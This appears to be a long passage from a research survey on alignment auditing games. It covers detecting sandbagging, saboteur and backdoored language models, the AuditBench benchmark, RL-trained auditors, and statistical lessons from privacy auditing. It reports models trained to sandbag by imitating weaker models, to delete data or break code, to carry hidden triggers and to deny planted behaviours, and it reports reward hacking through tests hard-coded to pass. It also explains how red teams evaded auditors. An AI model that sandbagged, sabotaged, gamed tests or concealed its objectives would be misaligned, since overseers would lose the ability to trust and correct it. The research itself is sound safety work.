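In the first phase, the auditors relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They ran the models with a range of system prompts, including some that should not help an honest model, such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in performance. Benign models showed such jumps too, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like that model's ordinary mistakes. The auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model they would deploy.

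Honest models also drew suspicion. An AI agent that compared transcripts found Baobab's score of 49.9% on a hard science test suspicious, since a score so close to half might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of the model that the auditors had been given as a trusted reference, with idle layers added, which made it look larger. The auditors accused it partly because they expected a model of that size to be more capable.

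The auditors trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. The probes might have helped, but the auditors couldn't establish what they had learned to detect, so they gave them little weight.

The auditors had some reason for caution. Double negatives set off false alarms in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. One check worked well. The auditors told each model to sandbag and looked at whether the probe's score rose. Oak's scores didn't rise, so the auditors rightly disregarded its probes.

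### Training on one example

In the second phase, the auditors trained a model repeatedly on a single correctly solved test question and measured how much the model's score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose so much that the auditors' confidence went from 25% to 96%.

The auditors ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking challenges, and they didn't train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one example would have raised its score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. They believe this would have exposed Oak, and that training Yew would probably have lowered the auditors' suspicion of it. With those two verdicts corrected, the advantage would have been 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, but this was calculated in hindsight by people who knew the answers.

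Baobab would have been harder to clear because its score on the science test rose by ten points after training, which the auditors took as a sign of sandbagging. Improvement at noughts and crosses was even weaker evidence of sandbagging, because most models reached nearly 100% with a single example. The opponent always played the same way, and the example contained a sequence of moves that beat it.

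Two other kinds of training were less effective. Training a model on one test and measuring it on another worked for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not for Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered no hidden ability in either model. The AI Security Institute adds that outside testers do not always have permission to train a model, and that messier tasks may have no perfect answer to train on.

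The same auditors had done much better in a trial game with five other models, where the red team made only a token effort and the benign models had no distracting habits. In 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the three benign ones, for an advantage of 0.5. In the real game, they had four times as many hours, but their advantage was −0.5.

This game has more elements of the formal game than any other described here. It has benign models designed to mislead, a referee who enforced the rules, stated access, a budget for the auditors and a threshold for success. It has no coin flip, no random choice of what to hide and no stated limit on the red team's working time. It also has only one red team, so the result shows that these auditors can lose but not how often they would.

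### Saboteurs that did not hide

An audit can also succeed completely against an opponent that does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to conceal the sabotage. The set also included two benign models.

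An automated agent tested every model with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting scenarios. One human auditor then had two hours to judge all five models and got every one right, for an advantage of 1.

On their own, the agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but averaging over many transcripts hid it. The human found this evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

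The choice of benign models explains part of the agent's failure. Both misbehaved more often than the models Anthropic had released, so the saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as released ones, the average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. The same agent's true positive rate against the same saboteurs would then have been 1 instead of 1/3.

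### Choosing between twins

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two models at a time. A red team had trained both for the same task and compromised one, and the auditors had to identify which. A blind guess would be right half the time, as with a coin toss. The study had six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models.

In the opening round, a small red triangle in the corner of a picture made the compromised classifier call it a truck. The best method changed each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, then compared how badly the two models did. It picked the right model in 82% of cases, for an advantage of 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. Adding random noise to the pictures picked the right model in only 58% of cases. Another method searched for the changes to the models' internals that most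 altered their output. It was right 43% of the time over 50 pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Even the best method never reconstructed the triangle, so the auditors could often tell which model had the backdoor but not what triggered it.

The red team also supplied hints. One gave colour statistics for the training pictures and made no difference to the best method. Another revealed that trucks made up 28% of the compromised model's training labels, compared with the usual 10%. When the auditors used this hint and looked only at trucks, the best method's accuracy rose from 82% to 100%. That accuracy, equivalent to an advantage of 1, depended on the hint, so a claim based on it would have to list the hint under the auditor's access.

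Language models were harder to audit. In one round, the red team had put private user data and secret instructions into a model's system message, the text that sets up a conversation, and the auditors extracted them without help. In the other three rounds, the red team hid the behaviour in the weights, and the auditors depended on hints. In one of these, they needed a strong hint to discover that a model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, which they did by comparing how well the two models predicted book titles. In a round about false medical advice, the hint was to ask for a story about someone with cancer, and the compromised model tended to give it a happy ending.

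In that medical round, the red team had finetuned only one of the models and left the extra layers from finetuning attached, which unintentionally let the auditors tell the two models apart by their structure alone. A referee applying the rule against trivial wins would have cancelled the round.

The meaning of "clean" also varied between games. In the other round with image classifiers, the compromised model had ordinary training on unaltered pictures, so in most other games it would have served as a clean one. The clean model had extra training to resist manipulated pictures. The auditors' best method always told the two apart.

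Auditors rarely have access to a model's twin. Suppose an auditor gives each model in a pair a suspicion score separately, then picks the one with the higher score. The share of pairs it gets right is its AUROC, the measure from the previous section. With an AUROC of 0.82, the auditor's advantage is 0.64 on pairs, but its best advantage on single models could be as low as 0.40 for a typical ROC curve. Methods that compare the twins directly cannot be used on a single model.

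Balappanawar and colleagues do not fix the budget, and their red team chose the behaviours itself. Their language-model rounds show which methods can work, but include too few pairs to estimate how often they work.

One of the agents that Anthropic built in 2025 received the largest possible hint, a full description of the behaviour, and had to write a test for it. Its tests separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The figure for an agent searching for an unknown objective was 13%, which suggests that much of an auditor's work is finding out what to look for. The comparison is inexact, though, because the behaviours were different.

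### AuditBench: 56 models and no clean ones

The games so far involved a handful of language models. AuditBench, the collection of 56 models from the first section, allows far more repetition. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. One of the agent's ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

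That tool is called scaffolded text completion. In text completion, the model continues raw text, such as the opening of a letter, instead of replying in a conversation. A model trained to deny its behaviour in conversation may still reveal it in the text it writes. In the scaffolded version, a second AI model writes up to 100 such openings at once, and the agent receives all the completions.

These averages combine very different cases. In one version of a model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that splits activations into interpretable features, and in 15 with scaffolded text completion. For another planted behaviour, uncritical praise for Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that read the model's internals helped, but the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write users'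 messages in bulk. If a method hardly ever finds a given behaviour, repeating it would gain little, but a different tool could find it almost every time.

How the red team planted and protected a behaviour mattered just as much. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest of the four types of model and in 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone. If the four types stand for four red teams, a claim about every red team has to rest on the results for the hardest type.

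Every model that the agent audits has a planted behaviour. The agent's instructions state this, and automatic messages repeat it during the investigation. The agent never has to decide whether a model is clean, so its success rate is not a true positive rate in the formal game's sense. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the original model showed each behaviour without the extra training, but only to check that the training had worked.

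The missing baseline also affects the naming task. The agent doesn't know the list of 14 behaviours, so the 71% chance of a lucky hit from the second section does not apply. But it could still hit by luck, since ten guesses about a language model may well include something like flattery. One could estimate this chance by running the agent on clean models and counting how often its guesses matched a behaviour drawn at random from the list.

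### Checking the planted behaviours

A missed behaviour counts against the auditor only if the model has it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later applied a stricter check to versions of these models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, before using them. It set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference from unmodified Qwen had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of 13 models passed. The 58.0% comes from larger models, so this result doesn't directly reduce it. But in the formal game the referee rejects models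 that don't meet the rules, and by this standard the referee would have sent nearly half of those tested back to the red team.

Planting a behaviour can also leave unrelated traces in a model. In a first version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data caused some models to continue past the end of their answer and invent the user's reply. A scan of 11,060 investigations found this fault in 2,240, all but five of which involved models that had gone through the tougher training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. In a game with clean models, an auditor could have used the fault to make correct accusations without discovering any hidden behaviour, much like the auditors who noticed the leftover layers in the medical round.

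### Good tools, poor use

A tool can produce strong evidence that an agent then fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure a tool by itself, they run it on a model and have a second AI model judge whether the output points towards the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test gave the agent little or no help.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called the tool. With plain completion, it found some behaviours in only about 15% of runs, while the scaffolded version revealed them reliably. Both versions rely on the same weakness in the model, but the scaffolded one does not depend on the agent to persist and think of good openings.

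Other tools distracted the agents. One supplied summaries of conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read these summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, although the summaries helped with some behaviours. Success fell to 22.3% with a tool meant to make models more honest by altering their activations. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

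In some runs, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. A tool that reads activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

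In the formal game, an auditor A is therefore a tool together with whoever uses it, so showing that a tool works does not show that an audit using it works. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had the same problem when they set aside a probe result that picked out Cedar. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

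### Training an auditor to accuse

One way to close this gap is to train the agent to audit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 by rewarding it for good investigations of other models. They wrote the target models' behaviours into system prompts that the auditor couldn't see, instead of training the behaviours into the targets.

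The first two rewards used to train the auditor failed. One scored how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a pass or fail to investigations of models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A more robust reward came from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and chose the better one.

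Rosu and Wang found that better comparisons were not enough to keep the false positive rate low, and that they also had to include targets with no planted behaviour in training. The formal game suggests that this is because, if every target has a planted behaviour, the auditor never encounters a clean model and so nothing discourages it from accusing one. In their best configuration, half of the training was on benign targets, so an auditor that accused every target would be wrong half the time, as in a game with a fair coin.

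The trained auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. Its score for avoiding false positives stayed at 99.6. It also came to rely on controlled experiments, varying the wording or the scenario and watching how the target's answers changed. Auditors trained with the failed rewards were more likely to press their targets for a confession.

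These scores cannot be read as an advantage against a red team, because nobody had trained the targets to resist investigation. The trained auditor's skill did carry over to the harder models in AuditBench, but that result covers only detection, since AuditBench has no clean models on which to measure false positives.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The headline results can't be compared directly, because a player who learned nothing about the models would score very differently from game to game.

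| Game | Clean models | Auditor's task | Result | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, human teams | None | Name the objective | 3 of 4 teams | Near 0 |
| Hidden objective, AI agents | None | Name the objective | 13% alone, 42% pooled | Near 0 |
| Sandbagging | 3 of 5 | Judge each model | 1 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 3 of 5, by clearing all |
| Overt saboteurs | 2 of 5 | Judge each model | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5, by accusing all |
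| Twins, best method on the truck backdoor | 1 of each pair | Pick the compromised model | 82%, or 100% with a hint | 50% |
| AuditBench | None | Name the behaviour in ten guesses | 35.5% to 58.0% | Unknown |

The 42% for pooled agents is lower than the 82% for the twins, but it may be the more impressive result, because guessing would score almost nothing in the pooled agents' game and 50% in the twins' game. Even after correcting for guessing, the scores would not be comparable, because the tasks and opponents differed. The pooled agents had to find one unusual objective with the help of the training data, while the auditors of the twins only had to say which of two image classifiers was the odd one out. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs had no training in concealment, whereas Taylor and colleagues' red team built its models specifically to defeat the auditors it expected.

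Even studies that use the same agent can test it under different rules. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses the AuditBench agent to look for slight biases, such as a preference for owls or for a brand of soft drink. It tells the agent only that the model may have a hidden behaviour, gives it 30 sessions per model, and counts a session as a success only if the final report names the exact preference, not just a general bias. A lower success rate under these rules would not show that the agent had become worse or that the biases were harder to find than the behaviours in AuditBench.

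Comparisons within a game are safer if only one field changes. The rise from 35.5% to 58.0% in AuditBench is good evidence for the scaffolded tool, because the models, agent, token budget and judge stayed the same. The fall from 0.5 to −0.5 in the sandbagging games is harder to interpret. Between the trial and the real game, the red team tried harder, the benign models acquired distracting habits and the auditors got more time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

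## How many trials does a measured advantage need?

Most of the games in the previous section produced too few verdicts for us to infer much about how an auditor would do on other models. Privacy researchers use indistinguishability games for measurement and have already worked out how many rounds a claim needs.

### Measuring privacy with a game

The best-known privacy game is membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without it, and measures how confidently each one classifies the record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's measurements and checks which curve better matches the confidence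 of the model under attack.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether the attack can identify anyone with confidence. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Averaging over records can also mislead. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the true positive rate at a false positive rate that low reached 99.9% for some records but averaged 4% over all records.

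The usual formal protection against such attacks is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Take two datasets that differ in a single record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, whenever one dataset leads to some set of possible models with probability p, the other leads to that set with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. Now let the set contain every model on which the attacker answers "in". The definition then gives

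TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Anyone who has measured an attacker's two rates can turn the inequality round to get a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If δ = 0, an attacker with a TPR of 0.10 and an FPR of 0.01 has an advantage of only 0.09 but shows that ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. An attacker with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.46 has the same advantage but shows only that ε is at least about 0.18. If the coin is fair, 91% of the first attacker's "in" answers are right, compared with 54% of the second's.

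### Catching a false claim

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on ε, and an attack gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this check to test a training method whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21. The researchers trained 100,000 models on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. Their attacker answered "in" if a model's error on that image was below a threshold.

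The attacker gave this answer for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and for 174 of those that had not. Its advantage was less than 0.05, but the ratio of the two rates was about 28. After a generous allowance for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They traced the error to code that added too little noise during training. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

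Small samples can mislead. If an attacker says "in" once and happens to be right, its measured false positive rate is zero, and the formula gives an infinite ε. Two more trials could add one false positive and one miss, removing the evidence. Auditors therefore replace each measured rate with the least favourable value that is still plausible, usually using the Clopper-Pearson method.

Tramèr and colleagues trained 26,000 models to find a suitable image and 2,000 to choose the threshold. They discarded all of these models before the real test, because an attack tuned on some models will look better on them than on new ones.

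The method can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm one, because a low measured bound shows only that the attack failed (*Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, 2021). The number of trials also limits the ε an attack can establish. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), an attacker who wins all 1,000 trials still cannot establish an ε above 5.60, because error rates of almost 0.4% remain plausible. Ten times as many trials would raise that limit by only about 2.3.

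### Many coins in one training run

Training thousands of large models is too expensive, so Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, play many games in one training run. The referee tosses a separate coin for each of, say, 1,000 records, includes or omits each record accordingly, and trains a single model. The attacker then guesses how each coin landed. If δ = 0 and training is ε-differentially private, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the other coins showed. If the attacker gets 600 of the 1,000 right, we can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 0.3.

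Auditing with one run instead of many saves computation, but it can give weaker bounds. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that the bounds from one run are valid, but for some algorithms they seem to stay below the true value however many records the auditor uses. With many runs and the right pair of datasets, the bounds approach the true value. Better attacks close part of the gap. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), one such attack raised the one-run bound by a factor of up to three.

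A red team could similarly get many trials from one model by tossing a coin for each of 40 behaviours and planting the chosen ones. But Steinke and colleagues' proof relies on differential privacy to limit each guess separately, and nothing similar holds for planted behaviours, which may strengthen or mask one another. The result would also apply to models with about 20 hidden behaviours, which may be much easier to catch than a model with one.

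### Has the model forgotten?

Privacy law can oblige a company to erase someone's data, and the company may then have to make a trained model "unlearn" it. Retraining without the data works but is expensive, so researchers have developed shortcuts. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, test them with the "unlearning sample inference game":

1. The referee randomly splits a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set. The last two are the same size.
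2. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then uses the shortcut to remove the forget set.
3. The referee tosses a coin and gives the attacker the model, along with records from either the forget set or the test set. The attacker says which set they came from.

The method's score is 1 minus the highest advantage that any efficient attacker achieves. Retraining should score exactly 1, because the retrained model has seen neither set. On a single split, an attacker might do better than chance because the forget set happens to contain clearer pictures. Tu and colleagues therefore play the game again with the two sets swapped, to cancel any such bias. They prove that two unrelated random splits would not be enough, because an attacker can then have an advantage of 1 even against retraining, in effect by recognising the records. An audit game could use the same swap by including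 every starting model twice, once clean and once with a planted behaviour.

In Tu and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, retraining scored 0.993, the best shortcut 0.888, and doing nothing 0.587. They attribute the high score for doing nothing partly to the weakness of current attacks. A weak attacker makes an unlearning method look better than it is, just as a weak red team makes an audit's result look better than it should. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) uses a similar game and warns that careless tests of unlearning give a false sense of privacy.

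### Why audits are harder to measure

These games work well partly because nobody can dispute the right answer, since the referee either included a record or left it out. With hidden behaviours, the right answer can be in doubt. In the previous section, only 7 of 13 models passed a strict check that they had the behaviour they were meant to have.

Trials in privacy games are also quick to run. Tramèr and colleagues could train two models a minute on one processor. By contrast, Marks (2025) estimates in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that Anthropic's model with the hidden reward-model objective took 8 to 12 months of staff time, and that another of similar quality would now take him 1.5 to 3 months.

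### What a perfect score shows

Suppose an auditor catches all n planted models in a game. If the true detection rate is p and the trials are independent, this happens with probability pⁿ. Any p for which pⁿ is below 0.05 is hard to reconcile with the result, so the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is

0.05^(1/n)

| Planted models, all caught | 95% lower bound on detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
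| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

In 20 trials, a single miss lowers the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate from 86% to 78%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so an auditor must test 59 clean models without a single alarm to show that the false positive rate is below about 5%.

Treutlein and colleagues' auditor judged all five models correctly, for a measured advantage of 1. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because random flagging would achieve this at most 3.5% of the time. But at 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs shows only that the detection rate is at least 37%, and clearing both benign models shows only that the false positive rate is at most 78%.

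The invented audit claim in the second section required an advantage of at least 0.6 and a false positive rate of at most 5%. Against one red team, the auditors flagged 18 of 20 planted models and 1 of 20 clean ones, for an advantage of 0.85. By the Clopper-Pearson method, the true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 68% and the false positive rate as high as 25%, so the advantage could be as low as 0.43. This bound is cautious, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst at once. Common methods that bound the difference between the rates directly give around 0.6, so the 40 rounds only just support the claimed advantage, and they fall far short of supporting the claimed false positive rate.

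Privacy auditors face a similar choice of method. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a Bayesian alternative to Clopper-Pearson that gives much tighter bounds on ε but relies on an approximation that may not be statistically sound.

### When many runs are few trials

The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated runs on one model are not independent evidence about other models. If an agent finds flattery in a model 16 times out of 16, this shows that it reliably finds flattery in that model, but almost nothing about whether it would find a secret loyalty. Testing several models that share one behaviour is only a little better, since the same clue may reveal the behaviour in all of them.

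In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 896 times with each set of tools, but on only 14 behaviours. If the agent had succeeded in every run, treating the runs as independent would give a lower bound of 99.7% on its success rate. For a claim about new behaviours, the number of trials is closer to 14, which lowers the bound to 81%. Even that bound assumes the 14 were a random sample of the behaviours that matter, but the researchers chose them.

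Statisticians have a formula for cases in between. If N runs fall into groups of m, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Here ρ is 0 if runs in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same result. AuditBench has 64 runs per behaviour. If ρ were 0.5, the 896 runs would be worth about 28 trials, and the margin of error on the best tool's 58% would be about 18 percentage points instead of 3. Comparisons between tools suffer less, because every tool faces the same 14 behaviours.

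Jälkö and colleagues found a related problem in privacy research. Researchers usually train shadow models on random halves of one dataset, and these models differ less from one another than models trained on fresh data would. If each model uses N of the N₊ available records, the measured variance is too small by a factor of about 1 − N/N₊, which is one half here. This makes the attacker seem better at telling the two groups apart, so a true AUROC of 0.69, for example, would appear as 0.76. Dividing the variance by the factor corrects most of the error. In audits, clean models derived from one original probably differ less than models from different developers, so an auditor who flags none of them may still flag a clean model from another developer.

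Jälkö and colleagues also show that when researchers pool the scores for many records and apply one threshold, the false positive rate can vary widely from record to record. An audit's false positive rate can vary just as widely from model to model. For example, if one clean model in twenty overuses double negatives, an auditor who always accuses those models and no other clean models has a false positive rate of 5%.

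### Why a losing auditor cannot just reverse its answers

In theory, an attacker that reliably loses can win by reversing its answers. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had an advantage of −0.5 in the first phase of the sandbagging game, which could suggest that they had found a good test but read its results backwards.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Suppose an auditor tosses a coin for each of two sandbagging and three benign models. The measured advantage is −0.5 or lower 19% of the time, and at least 0.5 in either direction 37.5% of the time. Ignoring the sign gives this auditor an average measured advantage of 0.375, although its true advantage is zero. Justifying a reversal would require choosing the direction after one set of games and testing it on new models, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they tuned their attack on models that they then discarded.

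The theory assumes that the game stays the same, but even an auditor who was reliably wrong in one game might not be wrong in the next. In Taylor and colleagues' trial game, where the benign models had no misleading habits, reversing the auditors' answers would have turned an advantage of 0.5 into −0.5. A red team that knew about the reversal could also defeat it just by making its sandbagging models look suspicious.

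### One bad model in a hundred

In the game, a fair coin flip decides whether each model has a hidden objective, so about half of them do. In practice, hidden objectives may be much rarer. Suppose one model in a hundred has one, and an auditor has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Out of 1,000 models, the auditor would on average flag nine of the ten with hidden objectives and 99 of the 990 without. Only 9 of the 108 flags, or about 8%, would be correct, compared with 90% in the game.

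An alarm still raises the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to 8%, which may justify a closer look, and a clean verdict lowers it to about 0.1%. An alarm multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR, the same ratio that bounds ε in privacy. An auditor with a TPR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.001 has an advantage of only about 0.2, but its alarms multiply the odds by 200, so 67% of them would be true. That auditor would be better for accusing a developer, while the one with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would be better for clearing a model because it misses far fewer models with hidden objectives.

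A second test on the flagged models helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same rates of 0.9 and 0.1, 45% of the models that fail both tests would be bad. If the same harmless habit triggers both tests, the figure stays close to 8%.

### False alarms from AI auditors

AI models that audit agents' work already have this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently investigated how a swarm of AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on having other AI agents read the evidence, and warned that these readers were often unreliable.

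Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested such readers on logs that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. They reran METR's tests with two models from its original study and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging. Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. OpenTools' summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with a 5% false positive rate and a 98% detection rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of logs contained misbehaviour.

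Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of this kind doesn't require anyone to know which alarms are true. If the auditor flags a share q of all logs, the share π that contain misbehaviour is

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The denominator is the auditor's advantage. With a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.05 and alarms on 8% of logs, π is 0.03/0.75, or 4%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the true FPR were 0.06, π would be 2.7%. Such errors change the estimate more when the auditor's advantage is low, because they are divided by a smaller number.

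These rates also depend on the examples. Most of the sandbagging cases came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, and the researchers then edited those instructions out of the models' written reasoning. Sandbagging that arises without instructions may look different. People decided the right answers by judgement, whereas an indistinguishability game sets them by coin toss.

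### The case for a standard score

Marks argues that alignment auditing should have a shared measure of progress. Researchers who design model architectures know they have succeeded when a model predicts text better for the same amount of computation. Alignment researchers often cannot say what would count as success, so newcomers do not know what to work on, and a few senior people's opinions decide which research looks promising. Marks proposes that auditing researchers build tools that help an AI agent win auditing games, and judge each tool by how much it raises the agent's success rate on a standard set of games.

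Several methods disturb a model's activations to make it reveal what it would normally suppress. Their inventors tested each one differently, so nobody can compare them. Under Marks's proposal, the same agent would try each method on the same models.

Marks attached large caveats to the proposal. Only one high-quality game for open-ended audits existed in August 2025, and he worried that researchers would develop methods that work only on model organisms. He suggested including commercial models whose faults were discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. AuditBench later added many more models, but all of them have planted behaviours.

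Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that great advances in science come from new concepts, which often cannot be scored on the old scale. He argued that a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people, and that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment instead of optimising a proxy someone else designed. Marks agreed about bad measures, but replied that Ngo had given no specific reason to think this one was bad, and that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

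Fabien Roger, another researcher, thought the agents mattered less than the models they audit. He expected most methods to succeed nearly always or nearly never against a given model organism, so finding a method that obviously works would matter much more than raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. If he is right, runs on the same model are highly correlated, and researchers would learn far more from a new model organism than from another hundred runs on an old one. Marks agreed that building the organisms was the hard part, but said that agents let researchers repeat the games and check their progress during a project. At his estimate of 1.5 to 3 months each, building the 59 organisms needed for a 95% bound would take 7 to 15 years of staff time.

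Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, supported the proposal but worried that the test models would be too unlike the ones he fears most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them and watching their behaviour works very well, but he does not expect this to work on more dangerous systems. More trials would not resolve that objection, because a confidence bound applies only to the kind of model that was sampled.

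## What do these definitions miss about hidden objectives?

Greenblatt's worry about unrealistic test models applies to the audit game however many rounds people play. The same is true of objections about what the coin represents, which models count as clean, how the red team plants flaws, and whether a worst-case opponent represents a misaligned model well.

### What the coin stands for

In an audit game, a coin toss determines the correct answer. There is no coin toss for a real model, so the claim that it has a hidden objective needs a separate definition, and nobody has supplied one that a referee could check. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies experimenting on model organisms partly on the grounds that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown.

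The label can be doubtful even for a planted flaw, because the coin records what the red team did, which may differ from what the model is like. Taylor and colleagues concede that their sandbagging models may not have represented themselves as holding back, and place them somewhere between a model whose abilities nobody has fully drawn out and a coherent schemer. Sheshadri and colleagues left in the quirks their original model already had, so an agent that reports one of those has found a real problem but scores a miss.

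The best reply is to define the flaw by behaviour. The invented claim in the second section does this by setting minimum rates at which a model must act on its objective and deny having it. Such a definition needs no theory of what the model wants. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that it is enough if an AI behaves *as if* it were reasoning strategically. In one of its examples, experimenters tried to weed out fast replicators among digital organisms by checking replication rates during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. The organisms had no objective to hide, but an auditor would still want to detect this behaviour.

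A behavioural definition covers only the scenarios on its list, but people worry about objectives because an objective would also guide a model in situations that nobody tested. If auditors find a bad behaviour in a real model, others can reproduce it, but nobody can confirm a verdict of "clean".

### No second model to compare with

Cryptographers can generate as many fresh keys and ciphertexts as they like, but a developer trains a frontier model once, so the referee has no supply of honest frontier models to draw clean samples from. The theorems on undetectable backdoors avoid this problem by specifying the distribution of honest models in advance.

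The obvious substitutes are finetuned versions of the model itself, as in the invented claim. But if the hidden objective arose before any finetuning, every version could inherit it, and the referee would still label half of them clean. An auditor who reliably spotted the objective would then flag planted and "clean" models equally often and so have an advantage of zero.

Models from elsewhere can mislead auditors in a different way. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the auditors used their benign reference model to judge how much an honest model's scores should rise when they changed the prompt. This did more harm than good because different benign models responded to different prompts.

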